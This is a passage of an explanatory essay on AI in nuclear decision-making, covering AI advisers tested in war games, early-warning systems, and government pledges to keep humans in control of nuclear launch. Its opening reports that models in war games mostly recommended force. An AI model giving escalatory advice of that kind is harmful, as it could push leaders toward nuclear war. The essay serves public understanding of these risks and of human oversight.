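Thought experiments cannot show that a real adviser would work this way, and the models in the war games mostly recommended force. But Elbaum and Panter's most effective change, which made the model reason about calming the crisis, is quite close to what Wheeler and Holmes have in mind. Such advisers would be worth testing in exercises with real leaders and officials, including cases in which the opponent does intend to attack, because an adviser that always attributed an opponent's behaviour to fear would also be dangerous.

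AI in early-warning systems might also give leaders more time to decide, which Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation. The benefit depends on leaders using the extra minutes to check the warning. Peters (2026), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, takes a similar view in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*. He wants the Pentagon to use AI to study how conflicts escalate, but thinks reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good.

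### Promises to keep humans in control of launch

Hardly any government openly wants a machine to decide on nuclear war. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States jointly promised to keep human control over nuclear decisions, and the United States and China made a similar statement in 2024. At a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, 61 states supported a document that also calls for human control. Erskine and Miller regard this as an international consensus.

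The consensus is still fragile in late 2026. The joint promises of 2022 and 2024 cover four of the nine nuclear-armed states and include no inspections or penalties. Chatham House suggests extending the agreement to all nine, or having leaders make separate declarations if a joint one is too difficult. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed it to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. In 2024 the government extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks this may be meant to keep attackers uncertain and does not prove that Russia prefers to launch on warning. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

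According to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, the competing powers have not agreed on what meaningful human control requires. A president could satisfy current promises of human control by approving a machine's recommendation within seconds. Erskine and Miller add that there may be several decision loops, since the United States alone has 18 intelligence organisations, each of which could give the president different advice from different AI systems.

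The promises also focus on the decision to use nuclear weapons, although software could mislead a leader long before then. Zala therefore wants governments to also assess the risks of AI in early warning, missile defences and other non-nuclear weapons, including the systems of allies without nuclear weapons, whose radars may supply the first report of an attack.
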